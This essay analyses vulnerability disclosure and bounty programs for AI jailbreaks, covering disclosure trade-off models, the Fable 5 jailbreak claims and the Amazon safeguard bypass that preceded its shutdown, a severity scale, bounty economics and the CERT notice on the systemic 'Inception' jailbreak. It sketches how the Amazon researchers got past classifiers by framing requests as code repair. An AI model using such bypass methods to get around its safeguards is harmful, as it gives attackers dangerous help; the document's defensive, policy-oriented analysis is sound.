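Someone who finds a flaw can publish it immediately, tell only the vendor, or tell nobody. In coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the vendor first and publishes only after a repair or an agreed delay, often 90 days.

People who favour immediate publication argue that a private report gives the vendor little reason to hurry. Its customers suffer most of the damage from an attack, and they can't complain about a flaw they haven't heard of. Publication puts pressure on the vendor and lets customers protect themselves, for example by switching off the affected feature. Publication also does less harm if attackers already know about the flaw, as they did with the 18 flaws that Bilge and Dumitras studied.

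Supporters of coordinated disclosure reply that attackers usually don't yet know about the weakness, and that once it is public, attackers can act faster than most customers can. A private report gives the vendor time to prepare a patch, and the deadline for publication keeps some pressure on the vendor to finish it.

Attackers never use most flaws, so announcing one can lead to attacks that wouldn't otherwise have happened. Even a patch shows attackers where to look. Secrecy makes most sense when nobody can repair the weakness and a second person is unlikely to find it independently. But the finder seldom knows how likely rediscovery is, and a vendor that only wants to avoid embarrassment can use the same argument to justify keeping any flaw secret.

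A rough calculation shows how much depends on what attackers already know. Suppose a vendor takes 60 days to patch a flaw reported privately and 31 days to patch a published one. If the finder publishes, attackers know about the flaw for all 31 days. If the finder reports it privately, attackers have either 60 days or none, depending on whether one of them has already found it. With q as the chance that one has, private reporting gives attackers fewer days on average if

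60q < 31

or if q is below about 52 percent. This treats a day of secret abuse as no worse than a day of public abuse. If publication even doubled the number of attacks per day, private reporting would do less harm at any value of q, unless customers used the warning to protect themselves. For the flaws that Bilge and Dumitras studied, attacks rose by a factor of at least 2 after disclosure, and sometimes by far more.

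### How disclosure affects patches and attacks

The 29-day difference in that example comes from *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006). The study combined records from CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates flaw reports, with those from the security website SecurityFocus. Disclosure made vendors 137 percent more likely to patch, and instant disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. Vendors also patched severe flaws faster, and responded more slowly when CERT/CC wasn't involved.

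The Shape of Code (2016), a blog, plotted how long the flaws in the study remained unpatched, using raw data from 2001 to 2003, and the curves don't show the faster patching that people expect from publication. This may be because people who find the worst flaws report them privately and vendors hurry to fix those. The 29-day estimate therefore depends on how well the statistical model separated the effect of publication from differences between the flaws.

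Vendors still often take longer than the usual 90-day deadline to fix a flaw. The Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' findings to vendors, records when it reports each flaw and when the vendor fixes it. In recent data that Mosk analysed, a group of large US technology companies fixed only 28 percent of these flaws within 90 days, while other vendors fixed 35 percent. Anyone who held strictly to the deadline would usually have published a flaw before it was patched.

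Pressuring vendors to release a patch also doesn't necessarily make their customers install it sooner. A study of 473 exploited flaws by Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute found that publishing exploit code before a patch was available did not make companies fix the flaws more urgently, according to a press release carried by TMCnet (2020). Exploit code helps attackers more than a description of the flaw does, so this finding is stronger evidence against publishing working attacks than against publishing warnings.

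The evidence on attackers supports the same conclusion. According to Mosk's summary, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) found in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?* that attacks increase in the short run both when a flaw becomes public and when the vendor patches it. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* found that attacks started sooner after full disclosure than after limited disclosure, though the total number of attacks was about the same.

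### What happened when AI multiplied the disclosures

Those studies date from a time when people found most flaws by hand. Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme of early access to Claude Mythos Preview, shows what happens when AI suddenly increases the number of disclosures. Mosk compared 13 companies in the programme with 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic's terms barred from all its models. The comparison covers the six months before the April 2026 launch and the six months after it, and uses this equation:

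log(1 + N) = α + δ + β × (Glasswing × Post)

N is the number of flaws in a firm's products that became public in a month. Each firm has its own α, which allows for some firms always disclosing more than others, and each month has its own δ, which allows for changes that affect every firm. Glasswing × Post equals 1 for a firm that has access to the model and 0 otherwise. β therefore measures how much more disclosures grew for firms with access than for the Chinese firms.

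Mosk estimated β at 0.784, an increase of about 120 percent, or about 36 extra disclosures per company per month on top of an earlier average of 29. When Mosk repeated the analysis with the launch date set a year earlier, the effect disappeared, as it should have. The number of high-impact flaws disclosed grew by even more, so the extra flaws weren't just trivial ones. Companies didn't take measurably longer to fix flaws that others reported to them, although the data are consistent with a slowdown of up to about 13 percent.

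Attackers exploited about 6.5 flaws a month from the 13 companies within three months of disclosure, both before and after the launch. The share they exploited fell from 1.7 percent to 0.8 percent because the average number of flaws rose from 377 a month to 845. So the smaller share doesn't mean that the companies' customers suffered fewer attacks.

The number of the companies' flaws with public exploit code rose by about two thirds relative to other large firms outside China, roughly in line with the rise in disclosures. Attacks didn't rise as well, which suggests that attackers can use only a limited number of flaws and choose the most rewarding, much like the work-averse attackers that Allodi and Massacci described.

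The counts are too small to settle the question. They rule out a doubling of exploited flaws but not a moderate increase, and they cover only the first few months. Mosk's main comparison group also makes slow exploitation hard to detect, because attacks on Chinese products often go undiscovered for months.

The study also provides little evidence about publishing unrepaired flaws, because vendors usually publish a flaw together with its fix. Glasswing partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month, by Anthropic's count, but access to the model added only about 470 disclosures a month across the 13 companies, so most of the discoveries were still private. Keeping flaws private is safe only while attackers can't find the same ones. It becomes riskier as comparable models spread, so AI raises q in the rough calculation above.

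### How a report took Fable 5 offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share an underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners. Anthropic had said that models of this class were too good at hacking for general release, so public access to Fable 5 depended on its safeguards.

Shortly after Fable 5's release, Pliny the Liberator claimed on X to have got past its safeguards and posted screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Anthropic denied this was a real jailbreak. The company said that some of the answers hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general, public information. It also said that Pliny had overcome the model's own refusals but not the separate classifiers that guard against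 the most serious misuse. Anthropic checked recent usage and found no sign that anyone had got dangerous help.

Pliny and Anthropic disagreed partly about what counts as a jailbreak. Getting past a model's trained refusals is a jailbreak in the ordinary sense, even if the classifiers still work and the answers are harmless.

Meanwhile, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found another way to get answers that Fable 5 was supposed to block. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about something else, and they encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a different account from Politico, in which the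 government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 |
| 11 June | Jassy tells US officials about the bypass |
| 12 June, 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to a source at the company |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives an export control order |
| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Both models are offline |
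| 26 June | The government lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns with a new classifier |

The order barred foreign nationals from using either model without the government's approval, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

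Some accounts blame Pliny's post for the order, but the evidence that Amazon's report set it off is much stronger. Anthropic names only the Amazon report. The detailed news accounts also centre on Amazon, although Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) says that at least five other companies called officials too. Pliny's post may have added to the alarm. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports that officials were alarmed by Amazon's finding and by a claim to have jailbroken the model from a second researcher, who may have been Pliny.

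The two sides give different accounts. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. The source at Anthropic said that the government had given no details of the threat. Both accounts could be accurate, since Anthropic did not think there was a serious problem to fix.

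### How serious was the bypass?

Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and helped write the international standards for disclosing flaws, read the report after Anthropic sent it to her. She said Anthropic was not paying her, according to an Atlantic article quoted by Willison (2026). In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers used code with publicly known or deliberately planted flaws. They got Fable 5 to repair the code and, after several manual steps, ended up with scripts for testing the repairs. Moussouris considers this ordinary defensive work and argues that no developer could block it without making the model worse for defenders.

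Anthropic's own tests support the view that the bypass gave attackers little. The company found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws. Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit one of them, and all eight other models Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could do the same. The exploit code is consistent with what Moussouris saw, because one way to test a repair is to try to trigger the flaw.

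These judgments come from Anthropic and from an expert it chose to consult. Dozens of security experts signed an open letter against the controls, but Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert to have read the report. The other signatories relied on descriptions of it and on their own experience with the models.

The government's concern was reasonable even if this particular bypass was minor. If Amazon's researchers could get past a safeguard within two days, a hostile state might do the same, and might find a broader method. Officials believed no other model on the market matched Mythos, so they had more to lose from a mistake. They also had less reason than usual to accept Anthropic's assurances. Herrera and Nolan report that officials had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos, then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more, including one they suspected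 of ties to China.

Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reports that suspicion of access by a China-linked group contributed to the order. Nolan adds that officials reportedly suspected such a group had already used the Amazon bypass. If they were right, the abuse began before Amazon's report, but nobody has published evidence for this. Anthropic said the White House hadn't raised Chinese access in their talks.

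Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official responsible for export controls, told Congress in July that the order was based on the government's evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". He said another part of the department, CAISI, makes such assessments (S&P Global, 2026). According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The government hasn't published an evaluation that would explain the order.

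Much of the dispute is about whether a narrow bypass suggests that someone will soon find a broad one. In its 12 June *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic said that thousands of hours of testing had not produced a universal jailbreak, and on 30 June it said that none had been found since. This supports its view that the bypass didn't show a general failure. But the model was offline for most of the time between the two statements, which left far fewer people able to look for one.

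### Did the disclosure speed up the repair?

Amazon's report to the government almost certainly led to a repair that its report to Anthropic alone might not have. An unnamed source quoted in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) said Anthropic at first did nothing because it didn't consider the issue real. After the order, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases.

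Moussouris was partly right about the drawback. The technique could be blocked, but the new classifier also interrupts more harmless coding and debugging. Blocked requests go to Claude Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same flaws and produce the same exploit. The repair therefore took little away from attackers, although it may stop them from building on the technique to reach abilities that only Fable 5 has.

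The shutdown lasted about 19 days. Retraining a classifier can take less than a day, as it did at Sangfor, and much of the delay probably came from negotiation and testing. Anthropic hasn't said when the new classifier was ready.

While Fable 5 was offline, nobody could abuse it, so Moussouris could discuss the report publicly without giving anyone a working attack on the model. A software vendor normally can't take a flawed product out of use this way, because customers keep their copies. Taking a model offline is very disruptive, however. Fable 5's users lost access to the whole model over a weakness that Anthropic considered harmless.

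The case could also change what people disclose. Ben Murphy, a policy researcher quoted by Nolan, warned that the order might make AI companies less open with the government. A company that expects a minor finding to get its model shut down has reason to let fewer outsiders test it. But outsiders who find a weakness have also learned that, if the developer ignores them, going to the government can get a quick response.

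### Scoring a jailbreak

Nobody had an agreed way to rate how serious the Amazon bypass was. In July, Anthropic published the draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale described earlier, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

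The scorer rates the jailbreak on four axes and adds up the points to get a provisional level. Anthropic lets the scorer raise that level if it seems too low for the danger, but not lower it.

The table shows two scores for a hypothetical jailbreak, one for when only a trusted reporter knows about it and one for after someone has posted it on a forum. The jailbreak makes a model find serious software flaws that no other tool can find. It works on many kinds of software, usually on the first try.

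| Axis | Question | Reported privately | Posted on a forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take attackers beyond their existing tools? | High | High |
| Breadth | How many different targets and tasks does it work on? | High | High |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort turns it into a working attack? | High | High |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain it? | 0 | Full score |

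The model is equally dangerous in both columns, but posting the jailbreak on a forum raises its discoverability score from the bottom of the scale to the top. That difference makes sense if the private reporter is the only person who has the jailbreak, but it is misleading if an abuser has already found it and kept quiet. Anthropic also gives the full score to a technique so easy to find that it "might as well be public", so the scorer has to estimate how likely others are to find it, as well as count who is known to have it.

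Publication can therefore raise a jailbreak's score, and Anthropic plans to use the scores to decide how to respond. Someone who finds a jailbreak and thinks the company is reacting too slowly would have a reason to publish it, as with software vulnerabilities.

On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon bypass would score CJS-0 however easy it was to find, because other models could do the same things. An official who thought the bypass exposed abilities unique to Fable 5 would score it much higher, so the scale shows where the two sides disagreed but doesn't settle who was right. The scorer also needs to know what other models can do, and on 12 June the government gave Anthropic only 90 minutes.

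Comparing a jailbreak with existing tools can also lead companies to underrate a weakness that all their models share. Each company can score the weakness as zero because attackers could use another company's model, even if the models together give attackers substantial help.

### Which lessons carry over to AI?

The case for immediate publication is weaker for hosted AI models than for software, because customers who learn of a software flaw can often protect themselves, while the people harmed by a jailbroken chatbot usually can't. For example, a woman has no setting she can change to stop a stranger from altering her photo. Companies that build products on a model are an exception, since they can add their own classifier or switch to another model. Publication can still put pressure on a developer that has ignored a private report.

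Coordinated disclosure also becomes harder when one jailbreak works on several developers' models. In Gray Swan's contest, one reusable attack worked against models from three developers. If the finder tells only one developer and publishes once that developer has repaired its model, the others may learn about the attack at the same time as people who would abuse it. Telling every affected developer first is safer but slower. If each of five developers had an independent 80 percent chance of finishing a repair within 30 days, the chance that all five would be ready by then would be only 33 percent.

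In software, organisations such as CERT/CC handle this kind of coordination, and vendors in the Arora data responded faster when CERT/CC was involved. CERT/CC may have handled flaws that vendors would have treated as urgent anyway, but it also had established contacts and could tell vendors which reports mattered. A coordinator for AI would need contacts at each company and the ability to test several models.

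Publishing a jailbreak's full method after a repair could still help abusers, because a repair rarely stops every variant. Anthropic says the few answers that get past Fable 5's new classifier aren't detailed enough to help an attacker, but answers that get past the repair of a more dangerous jailbreak might be. A developer can tell outsiders much of what they need without revealing the method, by giving the dates, the affected models, the severity and how well the repair works.

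Open-weight models are the hardest case because old copies stay in use, so publishing a weakness never becomes safe, even after a private report. The argument for secrecy is stronger than for hosted models, but secrecy leaves companies that run the same model unaware that they need extra protection. Warning those companies privately would be better, if anyone knows who they are.

AI also has no shared register of jailbreaks comparable to the CVE catalogue of software flaws. Mosk could compare disclosures with attacks only because public records listed each flaw, when it became public and whether anyone had exploited it. Without such records, we can't tell whether publishing jailbreaks leads to more abuse or faster repairs on average. Someone who finds a jailbreak also can't easily check whether somebody else has already reported it.

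### Proposals for shared reporting

Longpre and colleagues (2025) argued in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* that AI was far behind software security in flaw reporting. They recommended standard report forms, rules for how researchers should behave, and shared infrastructure to pass each report to everyone the flaw might affect. They also wanted developers to run disclosure programs that cover a broad range of flaws and protect good-faith researchers from legal action.

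The last proposal would do the most to address jailbreaks that work on several models. It would also create a risk, because a central collection of working jailbreaks would be very valuable to abusers. The organisation running the collection could reduce that risk by circulating a short warning widely and giving the full method only to developers whose models are affected.

Parts of these proposals now exist in some form. The CJS scale could give developers and governments a common way to describe severity, but it is still a draft and covers only cybersecurity. Anthropic has opened a reporting program for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 and plans to have staff watch the main reporting channels 24 hours a day. It has also promised to tell the US government quickly about significant jailbreaks and to share its new safeguards for independent testing.

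An executive order signed on 2 June 2026 provides for a clearinghouse where government agencies handle reports of cybersecurity flaws, and Anthropic has said it will take part. The order also directs agencies to set up a voluntary system for developers to give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release. Early access could help catch some weaknesses before the public can exploit them, but Amazon's researchers found theirs in Fable 5 after Anthropic had already tested the model with the US government.

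These measures mostly connect one developer with the government or with people who report jailbreaks to that developer. They don't ensure that a jailbreak reported to Anthropic also reaches another company whose model has the same weakness. They also let the government act before anyone has agreed on a severity score. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his agency can restrict a model if they don't follow the voluntary route. This gives companies a reason to report early, but they have no clear rule for when a reported jailbreak would lead to a shutdown.

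## Can bounty programs bring discoveries to developers first?

A bounty program, a standing offer to pay outsiders who report weaknesses, can bring some discoveries to the developer before anyone abuses them. It works best before release, when abusers can't use the model yet. After release, abusers may exploit a weakness before anyone reports it, or while a report sits unread.

### A race between reporters and abusers

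Suppose that people who would report a weakness find it at a total rate of r per day, and abusers at a rate of a. A rate of 0.1 means one discovery every ten days on average. If the two groups search independently and their rates stay constant, then

chance that a reporter is first = r / (r + a)

An abuser is first with probability a/(r + a). The developer then waits another 1/r days, on average, for a report. The head start is zero when a reporter wins, so if the developer learns only from reports,

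abusers' expected head start = a / (r + a) × 1/r = a / (r(r + a))

The table starts from r = 0.1 and a = 0.3 and shows three ways of making the odds even.

| Situation | r | a | Reporter is first | Expected head start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No program | 0.1 | 0.3 | 25% | 7.5 days |
| A bounty triples the reporters' rate | 0.3 | 0.3 | 50% | 1.7 days |
| A third of abusive finders report instead | 0.2 | 0.2 | 50% | 2.5 days |
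| Abusers find the weakness a third as often | 0.1 | 0.1 | 50% | 5.0 days |

Extra reporters help the most because they shorten the time until developers learn of a regression, even when an abuser finds it first. A bounty can therefore be worthwhile even if it persuades no abusers to report what they find.

The two groups don't really search independently, though. On the day a model comes out, bounty hunters, hobbyists and abusers may all try the same known attacks. If an update makes one of those attacks work again, they could all find it within hours, and tripling the number of reporters would barely change who finds it first.

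The opposite problem is that reporters and abusers may look in different places. Suppose a model has two weaknesses, and abusers find each at a rate of 0.3 per day. Reporters find one at 0.59 per day and the other at 0.01, so their average rate is also 0.3. The abusers' expected head start is about half a day for the first weakness and 97 days for the second, an average of 49 days. If reporters found both at 0.3 per day, it would be 1.7 days. A program that attracts many people to the main chat app may do almost nothing to find weaknesses in a little-used access route, such as the contractor platforms where Anthropic's classifiers were off.

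### What software companies get for their money

Software companies have run bounty programs for much longer than AI developers have. Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner studied three years of payments, up to 2013, for flaws in the Chrome and Firefox browsers.

| | Chrome | Firefox |
|---|---|---|
| Total paid | About $580,000 | About $570,000 |
| Bounties | 501 | 190 |
| Average bounty | About $1,160 | $3,000 |
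| Share of the flaws in security advisories that came from the program | 28% | 24% |

Google's browser bug bounty program got more than twice as many valid reports as Mozilla's for almost the same money. Google paid between $500 and $10,000 depending on the flaw, while Mozilla paid a flat $3,000, according to Infopackets' *Google, Mozilla Save Cash with Bug Bounty Programs*. The chance of a large payment made Google's program more popular, but the browsers also differed in their code and users, so the payment rules may not explain the whole difference in reports.

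SecurityWeek reported that the study concluded bounties were two to hundreds of times more cost-effective than hiring experts to find flaws. The payments don't include the staff time spent checking reports, which matters more when most reports are wrong. The programs found only about a quarter of the flaws, so both companies still depended mostly on other sources.

A program also tends to slow down as it ages. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, found that each hunter can expect to find only a limited number of flaws in one program. Attracting new people therefore matters more than getting the same people to search longer. Hunters also move on to newly launched programs, where easy finds are still available, and the chance of finding a flaw falls roughly as

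1 / t^0.4

where t is the time since launch. By week 32, discoveries come at about a quarter of the rate in week 1, even though later flaws pay more on average.

This is awkward for a permanent program, because a drop in reports could mean that few weaknesses are left or that hunters have gone elsewhere. AI developers have one advantage, since every new model or classifier gives hunters a fresh target. Anthropic's practice of running a dedicated bounty before significant classifier changes makes sense for this reason as well as for safety.

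A bounty program can receive many reports and still achieve little. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), another study of Chrome and Firefox, argues that a report's value depends on whether an attacker would have found the flaw before the company's own staff could find and patch it. The study found that outside hunters, internal teams and attackers tended to find different kinds of flaws. Hunters therefore catch flaws that employees miss, but a company may need to pay more for reports of the kinds that attackers prefer.

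### How often do two people find the same weakness?

Paying a bounty for a weakness prevents no abuse if nobody else would have found it. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 study by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the research institute RAND, examined a private collection of exploits for flaws unknown to the public. An average of 6.9 years passed between a flaw's private discovery and its public disclosure, according to Flashpoint. Ablon and Bogart estimated a chance of about 5.7 percent a year that someone else would find and disclose a given flaw.

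*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) found much more rediscovery, at 12.7 percent overall. Rates ranged from 10.8 percent for Chrome to 21.9 percent for Android. For these two products, more than 60 percent of the rediscoveries came within a month of the original disclosure.

The gap is larger than the headline rates suggest. At 5.7 percent a year, about 0.5 percent of flaws would be rediscovered in a month. Based on the Chrome figures, at least 6.5 percent would be rediscovered in that time, or about 13 times as many.

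The two studies, however, measured different things. Ablon and Bogart studied private exploits and could count a rediscovery only once somebody made the flaw public, so their figures left out anyone who found a flaw and kept quiet. Herr and colleagues studied products that many people examined and whose developers recorded reports, so they could see more duplicates. Some hunters may also have found the same flaws because they used the same tools or followed the same recent change in the code.

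Both rates are far below 52 percent, the break-even point between publishing and reporting privately in the earlier disclosure example, though neither measures the chance that a criminal has already found a flaw when an honest person reports it. If abusers' rates are similar, a private report will usually reach the developer before an abuser finds the flaw. A low rate also weakens the case for paying people to search, because many of the flaws they find would otherwise have stayed unused.

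Simple jailbreaks, at least, are probably rediscovered more often than software flaws. Anyone with an account can search for them, many people start with the same published techniques, and a jailbreak that works on one model often works on another. Anthropic also thinks many of the universal jailbreaks it has received exploited overlapping weaknesses. A complicated attack that took a specialist weeks to build may be rediscovered much less often. Developers could use duplicate reports to estimate how often each kind is rediscovered, but they would miss every abuser who found the same weakness and didn't report it.

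### What AI developers pay for

AI bounty programs differ most in whether they pay for jailbreaks. The table lists terms that four organisations advertised in 2024 and 2025.

| Program | What earned money | Top reward | Who could take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Universal jailbreaks of its classifiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | $25,000 | Invited researchers |
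| OpenAI, July 2025 | A single jailbreak that got ChatGPT agent to answer all ten biology and chemistry test questions | $25,000, for the first success | Vetted applicants who signed a confidentiality agreement |
| Google, October 2025 | Security flaws in AI products, such as making an assistant take unauthorised actions, but not jailbreaks | $20,000 before bonuses | The public |
| 0DIN, from June 2024 | Jailbreaks and other weaknesses in several companies' models | $15,000 | The public |

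Anthropic has since run more bounties on biology, and in 2026 it opened the reporting program for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. 0DIN is different because Mozilla, which launched it, doesn't make the models. A hunter can submit a jailbreak to 0DIN even if the model's developer has no program that would pay for it, and 0DIN can add the technique to the catalogue it uses to test new releases.

Restricting a program to vetted people reduces the risk of giving abusers practice, but it also excludes most of the people who might find a weakness by chance. Someone who jailbreaks a model outside a program usually breaks the service's terms and may lose their account. They would then have to admit breaking the rules to report what they found, which is why Longpre and colleagues wanted developers to promise not to take legal action against good-faith researchers.

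A bounty program's confidentiality agreement keeps a working attack away from abusers while the developer fixes the weakness. But if the agreement never expires, it also prevents the finder from showing that the fix failed or warning another developer whose model has the same weakness.

### Anthropic's February 2025 challenge

The best-documented public contest for jailbreaks of this kind ran from 3 to 10 February 2025. Anthropic put a demonstration version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet online and invited people to get past its new classifiers, which covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic was mainly worried about a model helping someone with basic technical skills to make such weapons, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Anthropic has a new way to protect large language models against jailbreaks*.

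Participants had to get answers to eight forbidden questions, one per level. HackerOne, which runs bounty programs for other companies, reports in *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* that the contest drew 339 researchers and more than 300,000 chats, and that four teams shared $55,000. One winning entry used a universal jailbreak, another used a nearly universal one, and the other two passed all eight levels by combining several jailbreaks.

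There were about 885 chats per participant and 75,000 per winning entry. Anthropic estimated the total effort at 3,700 hours, or 925 hours per winning entry. The prize money comes to about $15 per hour, and most participants received none of it.

The 925-hour total is not an estimate of how long one skilled person would need, because much of it came from people who never finished. Expert testers have since built universal jailbreaks for some well-protected models in under a day. But the contest showed that a large public crowd could find in a week what a company's own testers had missed.

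It also gave the developer a head start over abusers. Anthropic did not deploy a model with these classifiers until May 2025, so it had about three months to use what it had learned. The winners had broken only a demonstration, so an abuser couldn't have gained much by keeping the result secret. The classifiers in the demonstration and the later product may have differed, so some jailbreaks may have stopped working before launch without a specific repair.

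A deployed model also keeps changing after a contest ends. Fable 5 went through bounty testing before launch, but Amazon's researchers still found a bypass within two days of its release. Automated attackers may help cover the time between contests, since Anthropic's usually beat the best human entries. But abusers can also build automated attackers, which would raise a along with r.

### Jailbreaks that earn nothing

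Paying only for universal jailbreaks directs hunters towards the weaknesses that could give an attacker sustained help. It also keeps a developer from paying thousands of dollars for one answer that anyone could find in a library. If serious misuse takes dozens of answers over weeks, as Anthropic and OpenAI assume, this is a sensible use of a limited budget.

Bounty programs that pay only for universal jailbreaks are poorly suited to safety regressions, because many regressions affect only one subject or feature. Such a program would have paid nothing for a report that Gemma 3 answered more harmful requests than Gemma 2, which is a real regression but not a universal jailbreak, or for a report about Grok's photo editing, which needed no jailbreak at all.

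Willison noted that Anthropic described the Amazon bypass as narrow and non-universal, so it also would not have qualified under such a rule. If the bypass helped attackers as little as Anthropic's tests suggest, the rule would have worked as intended. But a developer would still want early notice of a finding that could get its model taken offline.

A small reward for narrow findings would bring in more of them, but many would be trivial, and staff would have to read every report. A reasonable compromise would be to pay hunters only for showing that the current version answers a set of dangerous requests much more often than the previous one did. The developer could check the claim by replaying the requests on both versions.

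### Finders who want credit or a better price

People who sell jailbreaks may have little reason to take a bounty. In the earlier invented example, a seller with 50 customers earned $5,000 a month. A $25,000 bounty equals five months of that income, but the seller can't be sure of getting it, since the developer may reject the report or may already have paid someone else. The seller does better financially by keeping the jailbreak if

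monthly income × months until it stops working > chance of payment × bounty

If the chance of payment is 50%, the bounty is worth $12,500 on average, and selling pays more only if the jailbreak keeps working for more than two and a half months. If the developer usually finds and repairs jailbreaks within one month, selling earns only $5,000. Faster repair therefore makes the bounty more attractive without requiring a larger reward.

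Software companies have never matched the highest black-market prices. An exploit could sell for up to $250,000 when Chrome's bounties stopped at $10,000, yet Google still received hundreds of valid reports. Most of the people who sent them probably weren't choosing between Google and the black market. They may have wanted legal income, experience or recognition, and many of the flaws wouldn't have interested a criminal buyer.

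Few bounty hunters could have lived on the money. Black Duck quotes figures from the security firm Trail of Bits showing that the top seven finders in one set of Facebook data averaged 0.87 flaws a month and $34,255 a year. Trail of Bits' *On Bounties and Boffins* (2019) discusses three proposals for keeping talented hunters: invitation-only programs, rewards that rise with each valid report, and grants that pay even when the hunter finds nothing. Trail of Bits objects that these measures are close to hiring a consulting firm, and that newcomers can't earn an invitation without a chance to build a reputation.

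Grants could suit AI developers anyway. A developer could pay a few people to check an obscure access route every month, even if a reward for success would attract almost nobody to it. This would raise r for the kind of weakness that had a 97-day head start in the example.

Hobbyists who want credit may prefer to post their findings publicly. A post can bring attention the same day, while a confidential bounty may take weeks and limit what the finder can say afterwards. Developers can make reporting more attractive by naming finders and letting them publish, at least in general terms, once the problem is fixed.

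Jailbreakers who want credit don't always publish their techniques. In July 2026, a month after publishing the viral Fable 5 jailbreak, Pliny the Liberator claimed to have a universal jailbreak but chose to withhold the technique. Someone who cared only about attention would have had good reason to post it.

Concern about misuse could explain the decision, but so could a wish to keep the technique working. Such a claim can also bring some credit without proof, since nobody can test a technique they haven't seen. Withholding a jailbreak from the public also doesn't inform the developer. In the race model, a finder who tells nobody adds to neither r nor a, and the developer stays as exposed to the next finder as before.

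### Reports that wait in a queue

The race model assumes that the developer learns of a weakness the moment somebody reports it. In practice, a report may wait for days before anyone reads it. Call that wait w. If reporters and abusers find weaknesses at the same rate a, then

chance that the developer reads a report before any abuse = ½ × e^(−aw)

abusers' expected head start = w + e^(−aw) / (2a)

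With both rates at 0.3 per day, a short queue does a great deal of damage.

| Wait before anyone reads the report | Developer knows before any abuse | Expected head start |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 1.7 days |
| 5 days | 11% | 5.4 days |
| 10 days | 2% | 10.1 days |

The head start was 7.5 days with a third as many reporters and no queue. A queue that delays reports by a little over a week therefore cancels the benefit of tripling the reporting rate. A bounty program that attracts more reports than its staff can read could leave the developer worse off than it would be without one.

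AI-written reports make this more likely. The volunteers who maintain curl, a widely used program for transferring data, ended their bounty in January 2026 after a flood of poor reports, many of them written by AI. As of July 2025, only about 5 percent of that year's reports had identified real flaws.

Jailbreak reports should be easier to check automatically than reports of software flaws. A developer can run the reported prompt several times and have another model judge the answers, whereas an expert may need hours to rule out a false software report. The judge model will make mistakes, and it may be unable to assess whether a technical answer is correct. But it could at least move the reports that reproduce to the top of the queue. AI tools also help honest bounty hunters find real weaknesses, so a developer that rejected every AI-written report would lose some good ones.

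### When nobody answers

The CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) describes two jailbreaks that finders reported to many AI developers. Both worked on products from most of the large developers with almost no changes. The centre rated them as low in severity on their own, but considered it a bad sign that the same weakness appeared in so many products.

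It notified Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral and OpenAI on 6 March 2025, 50 days before publishing on 25 April. It notified Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April, which gave them 38 and 17 days. Of the seven, only DeepSeek had sent a statement. The company classed the finding as a traditional jailbreak rather than a flaw in its system's architecture, and said it would keep improving its protections.

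The notice also says that various affected companies had provided statements and changed their services, which seems inconsistent with the six missing statements. Some companies may have replied informally, or the sentence may refer to Microsoft, which isn't in the list of responses even though its Copilot was affected. A missing statement therefore doesn't prove that a company ignored the report, but the finders and the public couldn't tell from the notice which products were fixed.

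One of these jailbreaks, which its finder had named Inception, came up again in December 2026. *Anthropic* (2026), an article on the Greek technology site iGuRu.gr, says that a security researcher had reported two jailbreaks to Anthropic and that the company had marked them as resolved. A few days before Anthropic's stock market listing in November, the researcher tried Inception again and found that the same prompts still worked on Claude. The researcher says Anthropic did not answer the new reports.

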